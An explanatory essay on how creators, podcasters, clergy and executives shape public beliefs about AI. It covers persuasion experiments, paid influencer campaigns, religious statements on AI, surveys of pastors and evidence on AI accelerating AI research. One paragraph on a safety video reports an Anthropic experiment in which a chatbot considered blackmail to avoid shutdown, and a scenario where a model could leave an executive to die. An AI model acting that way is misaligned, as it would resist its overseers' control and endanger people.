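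The quizzes were the most effective incentive. Participants who could earn money from them watched 11 to 15 videos from each assigned creator and spent about 10% more time on social media than the control group. The main results therefore compare only these participants with the control groups. The researchers assigned people in blocks of 13, with one place per block for each combination of creator type and incentive, so each quiz group started with only about 360 members. More than a fifth of the whole sample had dropped out by the late-October survey.

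People who followed either kind of progressive creator ended up about 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) more liberal on policy than the placebo group. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others. The effect is small, but at least as large as the effects researchers usually find for campaign advertising and door-knocking. In January 2025, when the differences in opinions had shrunk, these participants still gave more to liberal causes than to conservative ones, by a margin about 10 percentage points wider than in the control groups. They were no more likely to vote, protest or register.

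Part of the gap came from the placebo group, whose members became more conservative after following creators who rarely mentioned politics. The researchers attribute this to participants spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. If that is right, a creator can affect followers' opinions on a subject without discussing it, by keeping them on the app.

The mostly apolitical creators affected policy views about as much as the commentators did, although software classed about 20% of their videos as political, against 77% of the commentators'. If participants watched a typical selection of around 13 videos per creator, someone in the apolitical group saw about 13 political videos in total and someone in the political group about 50. Each political video from an apolitical creator would then have had roughly four times the effect. The researchers offer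 this as a likely explanation because they didn't randomise the number of political videos. Participants also rated the apolitical creators as more trustworthy and informative, and the effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed.

This fits the theory that parasocial ties make people more open to persuasion, although people who bond easily with creators may be easier to persuade anyway. Participants were also paid to follow the creators. Chmel and colleagues think that ties are stronger when people choose creators for themselves, which would make their estimates too low. But the paid quizzes gave participants a reason to watch closely, while real followers often scroll on after a few seconds, so the estimates could also be too high.

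For AI, the most relevant finding may be that people trusted a cook or a comedian on a subject outside their field. A cook who discusses AI once a month may persuade more viewers per video than a dedicated AI channel. Videos could change views on AI more than views on taxes, because fewer people have settled views on AI, but nobody has run the experiment.

### Joe Rogan and the cage fights

Ash and colleagues studied actual votes. People who like Rogan's politics may choose his podcast for that reason, so comparing his listeners with everyone else is a poor way to measure his influence. The researchers instead used events held around the US by the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts promotion for which Rogan has long been the lead commentator. When the UFC comes to a county, local young men listen to Rogan more, for reasons unrelated to politics.

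The researchers then compared which party's primary people voted in before and after a UFC event, in counties that had hosted one within the past two years and in counties that hadn't. A booming city might both attract the UFC and change its politics, so they also compared young men with young women and with older people:

effect = change in (young men − young women) − change in (older men − older women)

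Each bracket is the gap between men's and women's rates of voting in the Republican primary, among people who voted in either party's primary. The formula gives the change in host counties beyond the change elsewhere. Anything that affects all men, or all young people, cancels out.

The effect averaged close to zero across all elections, but it changed direction between them. In 2016 and 2020, when Rogan spoke warmly of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, a UFC event made young men about 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the Republican primary. In 2024, after Rogan had swung towards Donald Trump, it made them about 2.5 points more likely to do so. Trump is a familiar figure at UFC events, which might explain the 2024 effect without Rogan, but a pro-Trump crowd can't easily explain why young men moved towards Sanders.

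Other checks support this interpretation. There was no effect in primaries held in the same years without Sanders or Trump on the ballot, or in places that had hosted boxing matches or NASCAR races. The effect was largest near the venue.

The findings are still open to doubt because the change of direction is based on only three presidential primaries and the increase in listening was small. On any given day in the five months after an event, the share of young men who played something by Rogan rose by about half a percentage point relative to other people. Over 150 days, that is less than one extra day of listening per young man on average, a small increase to produce a 2.5-point shift in primary voting. A few new listeners might have changed their minds completely, or the events might have affected young men in ways that didn't involve the podcast.

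The young men who followed Rogan to the left in 2016 and to the right in 2024 were mostly different people, since someone aged 19 to 28 in 2016 was 27 to 36 by 2024. The study suggests that Rogan influenced whoever was young and listening at the time. If a host with this kind of influence changed his mind about AI, much of his current audience might change theirs too, for reasons that had little to do with new evidence. But listeners could vote for Sanders or Trump, and few elections give them such a direct way to act on a view about AI.

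### Who pays for the message

If creators can change opinions, people will pay them to do it. AI companies already buy ordinary product endorsements. Aftermath, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports that Microsoft and Google have paid creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. Payments to promote views about AI policy and risk are more contentious, and they come from both sides of the debate.

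The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how groups worried about human extinction from AI are recruiting creators. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns on this risk. All the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one collaboration it paid for got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The separate Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of their content must cover AI's effects on society.

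Sponsors' influence over content varies. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, said in *What if AI just keeps getting smarter* that one of its writers wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, and that ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. The video argues that future AI poses a significant risk of extinction. Hank Green, whose company makes SciShow, leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. He told the Inquirer that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship.

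Creators also exaggerate without sponsors. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The word came from a scenario in Anthropic's research paper in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Anthropic had stressed that the scenario was extremely contrived, but the new title left out this crucial qualification.

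The main known industry sponsor is Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal instead of state regulation of AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine, describes a campaign in two phases. Creators first praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. Later, marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars per video to say that Chinese progress in AI threatened American jobs, data and security, and suggested scripts for working this into a video about cooking or childcare. Some creators refused the offers. Like the fellowship that Chmel and colleagues studied,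 the campaign used creators to deliver a political message to people who follow them for other reasons.

A larger operation may be running on X. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles on AI, most of them favourable to the industry. Most of the posts had no label, and one that did named Build American AI. Dowdell found the campaigns by tracing shortened links that passed through a tracking address apparently belonging to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. One influencer who shared over a hundred of the links had publicly invited others to join the firm as paid influencers. This is good evidence that a campaign existed, but weaker evidence about who paid for it, because the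 links identify the agency and not its client. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, so a second investigation would be useful.

American disclosure rules leave a gap for this kind of payment. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides require creators who recommend a product to clearly disclose any connection to the seller, such as a fee, that people wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight they give the recommendation. That covers a creator Microsoft pays to praise its chatbot. The Federal Election Commission deals with elections, and Chmel and colleagues note that payments to creators can't be counted reliably because the commission doesn't require disclosure. A nonprofit that pays someone to say that America must beat China at AI isn't selling a product or naming a candidate, so it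 seems to fall outside both sets of rules. Axios reports that Build American AI doesn't have to reveal its donors, so even a post labeled with the group's name wouldn't tell viewers who funded it.

Creators don't always insist on disclosing that they are paid. In *Pay to Say* (2026), a sting by the news-rating company NewsGuard, 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote midterm election candidates without disclosing payment. The sting didn't cover AI, but the same creators could take either kind of job.

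Audiences sometimes notice things that regulators miss. Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* reports that viewers became suspicious when Green said "I appreciate the pushback", which sounded to them like a chatbot. Green said AI hadn't written the line, but he was concerned about how heavily he had come to rely on it for research, and he apologised. His fans knew his way of speaking well enough to be bothered by a single phrase. A sponsor's payment is much harder to detect from how a creator talks, especially when the creator believes the message or puts it in their own words.

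## Clergy and religious institutions

Unlike Hank Green, whose fans knew his way of speaking from a screen, clergy know many of their listeners in person and usually see them again the following week. Members who disagree with a sermon can tell the preacher at the door, and others may argue about it at lunch. In this respect, clergy resemble the opinion leaders of Erie County more than podcasters do, but clergy also hold an office, and some claim authority over what members should believe.

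Most clergy can't check a claim about AI capabilities any better than a podcaster can, but people come to them to ask how to respond to it. Suppose a company reports that lonely people who talk to its chatbot every evening feel less lonely after a month. A pastor who reads this might preach that a machine cannot love anyone, and that members should call on the widower at the end of their street. The sermon is about what people owe each other, so it doesn't contradict the company's result. Some listeners will still go home believing that chatbots make people lonelier.

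Religious statements about AI are easier to assess if readers separate the factual premises from the moral conclusions. A factual premise can be wrong or go out of date, which undermines the moral conclusions that depend on it but not those that hold whatever AI can do.

### The Pope's letter

The most prominent religious statement on AI so far is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) by Pope Leo XIV, who signed it on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The choice of date frames AI as a second Industrial Revolution. This is partly a forecast about how deeply AI will change work, which economists can dispute while still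 accepting that workers have dignity.

According to Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, Leo holds that technology is neither hostile to humanity nor "inherently evil", but that it is "never neutral" because it takes on the traits of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. One scholar, in comments published by the Catholic University of America, welcomed the letter's "careful claims which are testable" but thought that survey data could not address its deepest concerns. The table sorts four of the letter's themes by whether survey data can address them.

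| Theme | What evidence could settle | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is never neutral | Whether AI systems reflect the choices of those who build and fund them | How much blame each of those people deserves for a harm |
| AI should not concentrate power | How much of the money and computing power a few companies control | How much is too much |
| Loneliness and love in an age of machines | Whether regular chatbot users become lonelier | Whether a machine's company is a worthy substitute for a person's |
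| Idolatry of AI | How many people take spiritual questions to a chatbot | Whether doing so amounts to worshipping a false god |

The Pope is a non-technical intermediary when he makes factual claims about AI. A thousand priests who repeat those claims add almost nothing to the evidence for them, much like the followers who repeat a guru's views in Goldman's example. His moral claims are different, because Catholics regard moral teaching as part of the Pope's job.

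Photographs in the Associated Press's *'Love my woke pope'* (2026) show Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, at the presentation at the Vatican. Having an AI researcher nearby may help a religious leader get technical details right. It also gives an AI company some of the Church's respectability, much as journalists who quote industry-linked academics give respectability to the companies that pay those academics. Olah's attendance is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the text.

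The letter reached well beyond Catholic circles. Hatch (2026) analysed it for a Baptist news site in *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo’s Magnifica Humanitas*. By late August, Bill Gates and a Silicon Valley congressman had endorsed it (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*).

### From Rome to the parish

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about 42,000 words long, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"*. When the Pew Research Center analysed sermons that American churches had posted online in 2019, the median Catholic homily lasted 14 minutes. At 150 words a minute, a priest could read only 2,100 words in that time, or 5% of the encyclical. A Vatican department has issued a pastoral proposal to accompany it, but priests still decide which parts to leave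 out.

On 12 July, seven weeks after the encyclical's release, the Irish parish of Rahan's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gave parishioners a passage from the letter's spiritual conclusion. The passage commends the "wise architect" who builds for the common good, and asks people to accept human limitations as natural and good. Someone who read only this passage would learn how Leo wants Christians to live, but nothing about what AI systems can do. This is one parish's website, and other parishes may have chosen quite different passages.

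Many Catholics probably heard about the encyclical from someone other than a priest. *'Love My Woke Pope'*, an Associated Press story carried by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, describes an Instagram video in which two friends drink margaritas while studying a printout of the encyclical. The video had passed 3 million views. An Instagram view may last only a few seconds, but few homilies reach even 3,000 people.

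Protestant churches often have no central authority like Rome. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the US, passes resolutions at its annual meeting. These do not bind pastors or churches, which govern themselves (Christianity Today, 2025). In 2023 the convention's delegates called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*). They also wanted to approach it with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection" (The Christian Post), meaning hope that rests on God's final plan for the world.

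Both outlets reported that this was believed to be the first such statement from a denomination, in such similar words that they probably had one source. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had published its *Rome Call for AI Ethics* three years earlier, so the claim is true only if a Vatican academy doesn't count as a denominational body. A reader who saw the claim in both outlets might well not question it.

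The reasoning in Southern Baptist resolutions is easy to follow because "whereas" clauses state the scriptural and factual premises and "resolved" clauses state the conclusions. For example, a text against assisted suicide in the *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) first notes that the practice is legal in at least thirteen states. A pastor who quotes only the conclusions leaves members with no facts to check. At the June 2026 meeting, delegates affirmed the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology, according to Baptist Messenger. That subject is much narrower than Leo's, and pastors have plenty of first-hand experience with it.

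### Rulings that depend on what AI can do

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of legal scholars that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, adopted a ruling on AI in Doha in May 2025. *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits developing and using AI by default, on six conditions. AI must be lawful in its purpose, funding and outcomes; bring benefit and prevent harm; not insult religions; protect information and people's rights; not threaten security; and be used in an honest, documented and transparent way. The academy also recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality.

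This ruling claims that AI simulates human intelligence, has many benefits and may do harm. These claims are so general that they are unlikely to become outdated. But general teaching from a central authority can leave difficult technical questions to local clergy. A local imam, for example, may have to decide whether a particular app protects users' information without any way of inspecting it.

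Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious rulings, ruled that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, because this risks conjecture, inaccuracy and misrepresentation. iAfrica's opening sentence reported this as a ban on any use of AI to interpret the Quran, and the narrower wording appeared only in the second sentence. A student who asks a chatbot for a first explanation and then checks a recognised commentary would be breaking the rule as described in the first sentence, but apparently not as described in the second.

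The ruling also rests partly on a claim about AI's capabilities, that it makes mistakes about the Quran. If AI systems stopped making such mistakes, this argument would lose its force, although a scholar could still object that interpretation requires a believer's judgment. Dar al-Ifta tells people to consult qualified scholars and trusted institutions instead of AI. As one of those institutions, it has an interest in the question as well as expertise. It has also engaged with the technology, hosting a conference in August 2025 on muftis in the age of AI with participants from more than eighty countries, according to Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt’s grand mufti announces the recommendations of the 10th international fatwa*.

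In remarks reported by the Muslim Council of Elders, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, one of the most senior figures in Sunni Islam, argued that the world should worry less about how far AI will advance than about who will regulate it, on what values, and who will answer for it. Listeners who take his argument seriously might care more about AI policy without changing their beliefs about what AI can do.

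### What pastors and churchgoers told pollsters

Three recent American surveys polled clergy and churchgoers about AI. Two are by Lifeway Research, the research arm of a Southern Baptist publisher, and one is by Barna, a polling firm that specialises in religion.

| Survey | Who answered | Design | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeway, September 2025 | 1,003 senior Protestant pastors | Phone interviews, random sample from a list of all Protestant churches, ±3.3 points | 42% use AI for ministry |
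| Lifeway, September 2025 | 1,200 Protestant churchgoers | Separate survey | 61% are concerned about AI's influence on Christianity |
| Barna, December 2025 | 442 Protestant pastors | Online, with quotas for church size, denomination and region | 13% do not use AI at all |

Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* found that 42% of pastors used AI, while a Barna survey three months later found that 87% did. The difference in questions probably accounts for much of the gap. Lifeway had pastors choose one description of their use, so a pastor who had made a single poster with AI might have chosen "waiting to see better examples" instead of "experimenting". Barna reported use task by task, and a list of tasks reminds people of uses they had forgotten. Barna's survey was also online, and people who answer online surveys are likely to be more at ease with technology. Lifeway's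 figure is the better guide to how many pastors would call themselves users, and Barna's to how many have tried AI for something.

Barna conducted its research with Gloo, a technology company that sells software to churches, including AI tools. Barna's *New Research* claims in its opening summary that writing sermons with AI "has nearly doubled since 2024". According to the text below the summary, the earlier figure, 12%, was the share of pastors who were comfortable with doing this, while the later one, 24%, was the share who did it. Some pastors could have been doing it in 2024 without being comfortable with it, so the two figures can't show that the practice doubled. People who read only the summary could come away believing in a trend that Barna didn't measure.

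Pastors' own use of AI could influence what they tell their congregations, though none of these surveys asked what they had said about it. Half of the pastors Barna surveyed used AI for brainstorming, 37% for graphic design and 36% for researching biblical or theological topics. That experience helps them talk about chatbots' mistakes, but not about AI's effects on society. Some also have a personal stake in what they say. In the survey, 63% worried about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders, and a warning against asking a chatbot for spiritual advice protects pastors' jobs, even if it is wise.

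Barna found that 71% of pastors felt cautious about AI, compared with 36% of practising Christians, and 10% felt excited, compared with 32%. Lifeway asked pastors which of six concerns they had about using AI for ministry. The last column gives a rough judgment of whether a more reliable system would remove each concern.

| Concern | Pastors (%) | Would a more reliable AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
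| AI content must be edited, assuming it contains errors | 84 | Largely |
| It is hard to ensure that AI uses only reliable sources | 81 | Largely |
| The programming may be biased | 76 | Partly |
| Users don't disclose AI's help | 62 | No |
| AI-created content from other sources is plagiarism | 59 | No |
| God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person | 55 | No |

Progress in AI could make pastors' most common concerns obsolete. A pastor who tells members to avoid AI because it makes mistakes will have to revise that advice as it makes fewer. The argument that God speaks through people doesn't depend on AI's accuracy. Baptists were the most likely to choose this argument about personhood, at 66%, compared with 47% of Methodists. Because pastors picked from a list about ministry, the survey can't show whether they also worry about weapons, jobs or human extinction.

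The finding that 61% of churchgoers are concerned about AI covers only its influence on Christianity, not on the world. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that concern was higher among people with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among others (55%). Churchgoers were split on whether they would value a sermon that applied biblical principles to AI, with 42% agreeing and 43% disagreeing. About half of those under 50 wanted such a sermon, but only a third of those aged 65 and over did.

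### What people hear in church

In April 2026, Pew asked 1,391 Americans who attend services at least once or twice a month what their clergy had spoken about in the past few months. *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (Alper, 2026) reports that 66% had heard about at least one of seven issues, with abortion, Israel and homosexuality among the most common. The survey shows that clergy often discuss public issues, but not whether they discuss AI, which was not on the list. It also took place six weeks before Leo's letter came out. Respondents may also remember sermons that annoyed them better than others.

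There appears to be no published analysis of what clergy say about AI in their sermons. Pew's 2019 study of nearly 50,000 sermons from more than 6,000 churches provides a method, and searching newer recordings for mentions of AI would require few resources. The search would miss churches that don't post their sermons online. These are probably smaller, and Lifeway found that pastors of the smallest churches were the most likely to be ignoring AI.

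### The climate precedent

The closest tested case is another papal encyclical on a technical subject, Pope Francis's *Laudato Si'* (June 2015), which covered climate change and care for the environment. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) analysed a survey of 2,755 Americans who answered either shortly before or shortly after its release. They found no general rise in concern about climate change. Among people who had heard of the encyclical, liberals were more concerned and conservatives less concerned than people with similar views who hadn't. Conservative Catholics, whose Pope and political allies disagreed, tended to rate the Pope as less credible on climate change. People who follow the news closely are more likely both to have heard of an encyclical and to hold firmly partisan views, so the encyclical may not have caused all of this polarisation.

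In a more encouraging experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017), Americans who briefly saw Pope Francis before answering questions were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. The two studies are compatible, because a person can come to see a subject in moral terms without becoming more worried about it. A reminder of the Pope seconds before the question is also a far stronger prompt than a half-remembered news story.

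Many Catholics may have heard little about *Laudato Si'* from their own bishops. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke (2021) examined more than 12,000 columns that US bishops wrote for diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019. Only 93, or 0.8%, mentioned climate change. Columns are not homilies, but priests get little encouragement to preach on a subject their bishop never writes about. In Pew's 2026 survey, 15% of regular attenders had recently heard clergy call for protecting the environment, while 3% had heard them oppose environmental regulations.

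Silence can mislead people about what their clergy think. Stylianos Syropoulos and Gregg Sparkman (2025) found that nearly nine in ten American Christian leaders accepted that humans contribute to climate change, but about half had never raised it with their congregations. Christians underestimated the share of leaders who accepted it by around 40 percentage points. Those told the true figure became more likely to think that fellow members accepted climate change and would discuss it, and that acting on it fitted their church's values. Learning the figure changed how people saw their church, which could matter a good deal for whether they speak up, but there is weaker evidence that it changed their own views on climate change.

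The results look mixed largely because the studies tested different steps in how religious messages reach people. An encyclical that few bishops discuss can't have much influence through sermons, and one that people hear about through partisan news may seem partisan. Neither problem arises when people learn what their own pastor believes.

Leo may have an easier time than Francis on the second, because opinion on AI hasn't yet settled along party lines. In June 2026, 78% of US Catholics viewed him favourably, according to *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (Hertzler-McCain, 2026). But 84% of Democratic-leaning Catholics approved of him, compared with 72% of Republican-leaning ones, according to *Survey*, a version of the same story (Hertzler-McCain, 2026). If one party adopts his position on AI as its own, the pattern that Li and colleagues found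 could easily recur.

The experiment on climate leaders is harder to apply to AI. Clergy who accept that humans are warming the planet agree with nearly all climate scientists, so telling people what those clergy believe also points them towards the evidence. AI researchers disagree widely about the largest risks, and a consensus among pastors wouldn't settle that disagreement. Researchers could still tell churchgoers that 71% of pastors feel cautious about AI and measure any change in their beliefs. They would first have to find out what the pastors are cautious about, because a pastor who dislikes plagiarised sermons and one who fears human extinction could give the same answer.

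## Executives and employers

Unlike intermediaries such as pastors, employers can lay people off, so executives who talk about what AI can do are often also explaining a decision. Half of the employees in Edelman's American sample trusted their own chief executive about AI.

The head of an AI company is a source of claims about AI. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Sam Altman of OpenAI describes a new model, he is talking about his own product, often from results that nobody outside the company has seen. Amodei has a doctorate in physics, but while technical training gives him better information, he has no less reason to present it favourably. By contrast, the head of a supermarket chain who tells staff that AI can now do the accounts is an intermediary, usually a non-technical one, and probably heard this from a supplier, a consultant or the news.

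### Why warn people about your own product?

Several AI chief executives have made alarming public statements about the technology, although chief executives normally reassure customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* lists Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs, and a forecast by Alex Karp of the data company Palantir that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters. David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI adviser, complained that such remarks were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

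One explanation for these warnings is money. A product that could replace millions of office workers frightens those workers, but investors may see a large market. Calling AI dangerous also suggests that only a few careful companies should build it. Anthropic, which argues roughly this, raised $30 billion in February 2026. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed the warnings to fundraising, self-justification and a little ego. Warnings can also help companies hire, because researchers who worry about AI may prefer a boss who worries too. And they can build support for rules that a large company already meets and a smaller rival can't afford.

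The warnings are also bad for business, which weakens the commercial explanation for them. Several AI chiefs told Axios privately that they feared public hostility could produce a movement to ban AI by 2028. Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Some critics think the companies warn too little. In a 2026 essay on AI that helps build its successors, Anthropic wrote that slowing the technology down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the company was right to speak up but understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

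Executives and employers probably have mixed motives for what they say about AI. Knowing those motives would not be enough to judge their claims, because sincere and self-interested people can both be right or wrong. When a claim includes a date or a number, listeners can check it against what happened, whatever the motive.

### Predictions that have come due

| Executive | Prediction | What happened |
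|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI, July 2023 | Most outsourced coders in India gone within two years | India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in 2025, more than the year before |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | AI that works like a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | Depends on what a mid-level engineer does |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | Too early, but much closer by late 2026 |
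| Arvind Krishna, IBM, March 2025 | AI writing 20% to 30% of code, not 90% | Far too low for the leading AI companies |

Mostaque was plainly wrong. Zuckerberg's prediction, made on Joe Rogan's podcast, is hard to judge because he didn't say how to test it. By the end of 2025, AI could write and debug a good deal of software by itself, but a mid-level engineer also spends time finding out what colleagues want.

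Amodei's forecast missed both of its deadlines for the industry as a whole. But by autumn 2026 AI was writing over 75% of production code at Google DeepMind, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), and a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Krishna's reply to Amodei sounded more sensible at the time, but it now describes the leading companies less accurately than Amodei's forecast does with a year added.

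Even a correct figure for the share of code written by AI is easy to misread. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so AI can write most of the lines while people do much of the engineering. Amodei said in 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, which conflicts with the idea that programming is ending.

These four predictions are well known, and they aren't a fair sample because people tend to remember bold ones. Others can't be scored yet. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

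### How fast is AI speeding up AI?

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. If it happens quickly, people may have little time to test each new system. AI companies hold most of the evidence on how far this has progressed.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the pace of progress seen before AI contributed much to research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported this accurately and included the company's admission that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with other parts of the report, including that the company had raised its estimate of one broad category of risk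 from "very low" to "low".

Even an accurate retelling could mislead, because the public report was less informative than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions and calculated from numbers in the private one that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would imagine something lower. In Anthropic's defence, the private version also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

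In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

METR also made its own estimate, after eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.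 The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of this, which is better than trusting Anthropic, because METR doesn't sell the models and kept control of its conclusions.

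By November, several different numbers for the speed-up were in circulation:

| Figure | What it describes | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff felt at their own work, in informal polls on the office chat system | Anthropic employees |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's output, worked out from the 8 | One METR researcher |
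| About 2 times | The pace at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | METR |
| Nothing significant | The overall pace of AI research at Google | Google |

A podcaster looking for a headline figure would probably choose the 12 or the 8. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which published the 8, warns that it almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher, converted the 8 into an estimate of research output by assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some colleagues disagreed with him.

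Staff could feel 12 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how; she works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly through better algorithms and partly through more computing power. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast for the total to double, because (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need computers. In a simple model where both matter equally,

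research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the output with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to what staff reported, but the match is weak support, since the model has adjustable assumptions and the staff voted with emoji.

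Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Either is enough under the policy, so Anthropic could announce this without conceding that it had been wrong in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that others were surprised, because the company's documents had already given estimates of 1.5 and then 1.7 that autumn.

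Google's statements are harder to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster launches.

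Both statements could be true. The report dealt with the pace of research as a whole, and AI can help a great deal with some steps while others, such as waiting for a training run, take as long as ever. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, but four releases in five weeks show a faster launch schedule, not necessarily faster progress. The setting probably also affected the tone. Writers of a safety report have reason to be cautious about announcing an acceleration, while someone giving an interview has reason to sound excited in a year when Google's parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure. Neither statement included a number that would let readers test one against the other.

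*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) included the important qualification that Kavukcuoglu didn't say the loop runs on its own, but the headline presented self-improvement as driving the whole run of releases. The News International's headline used the phrase "AI betterment", which would not help readers look up the subject.

### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The announcement makes two claims about AI capability, that the system is new and that AI found it more or less alone.

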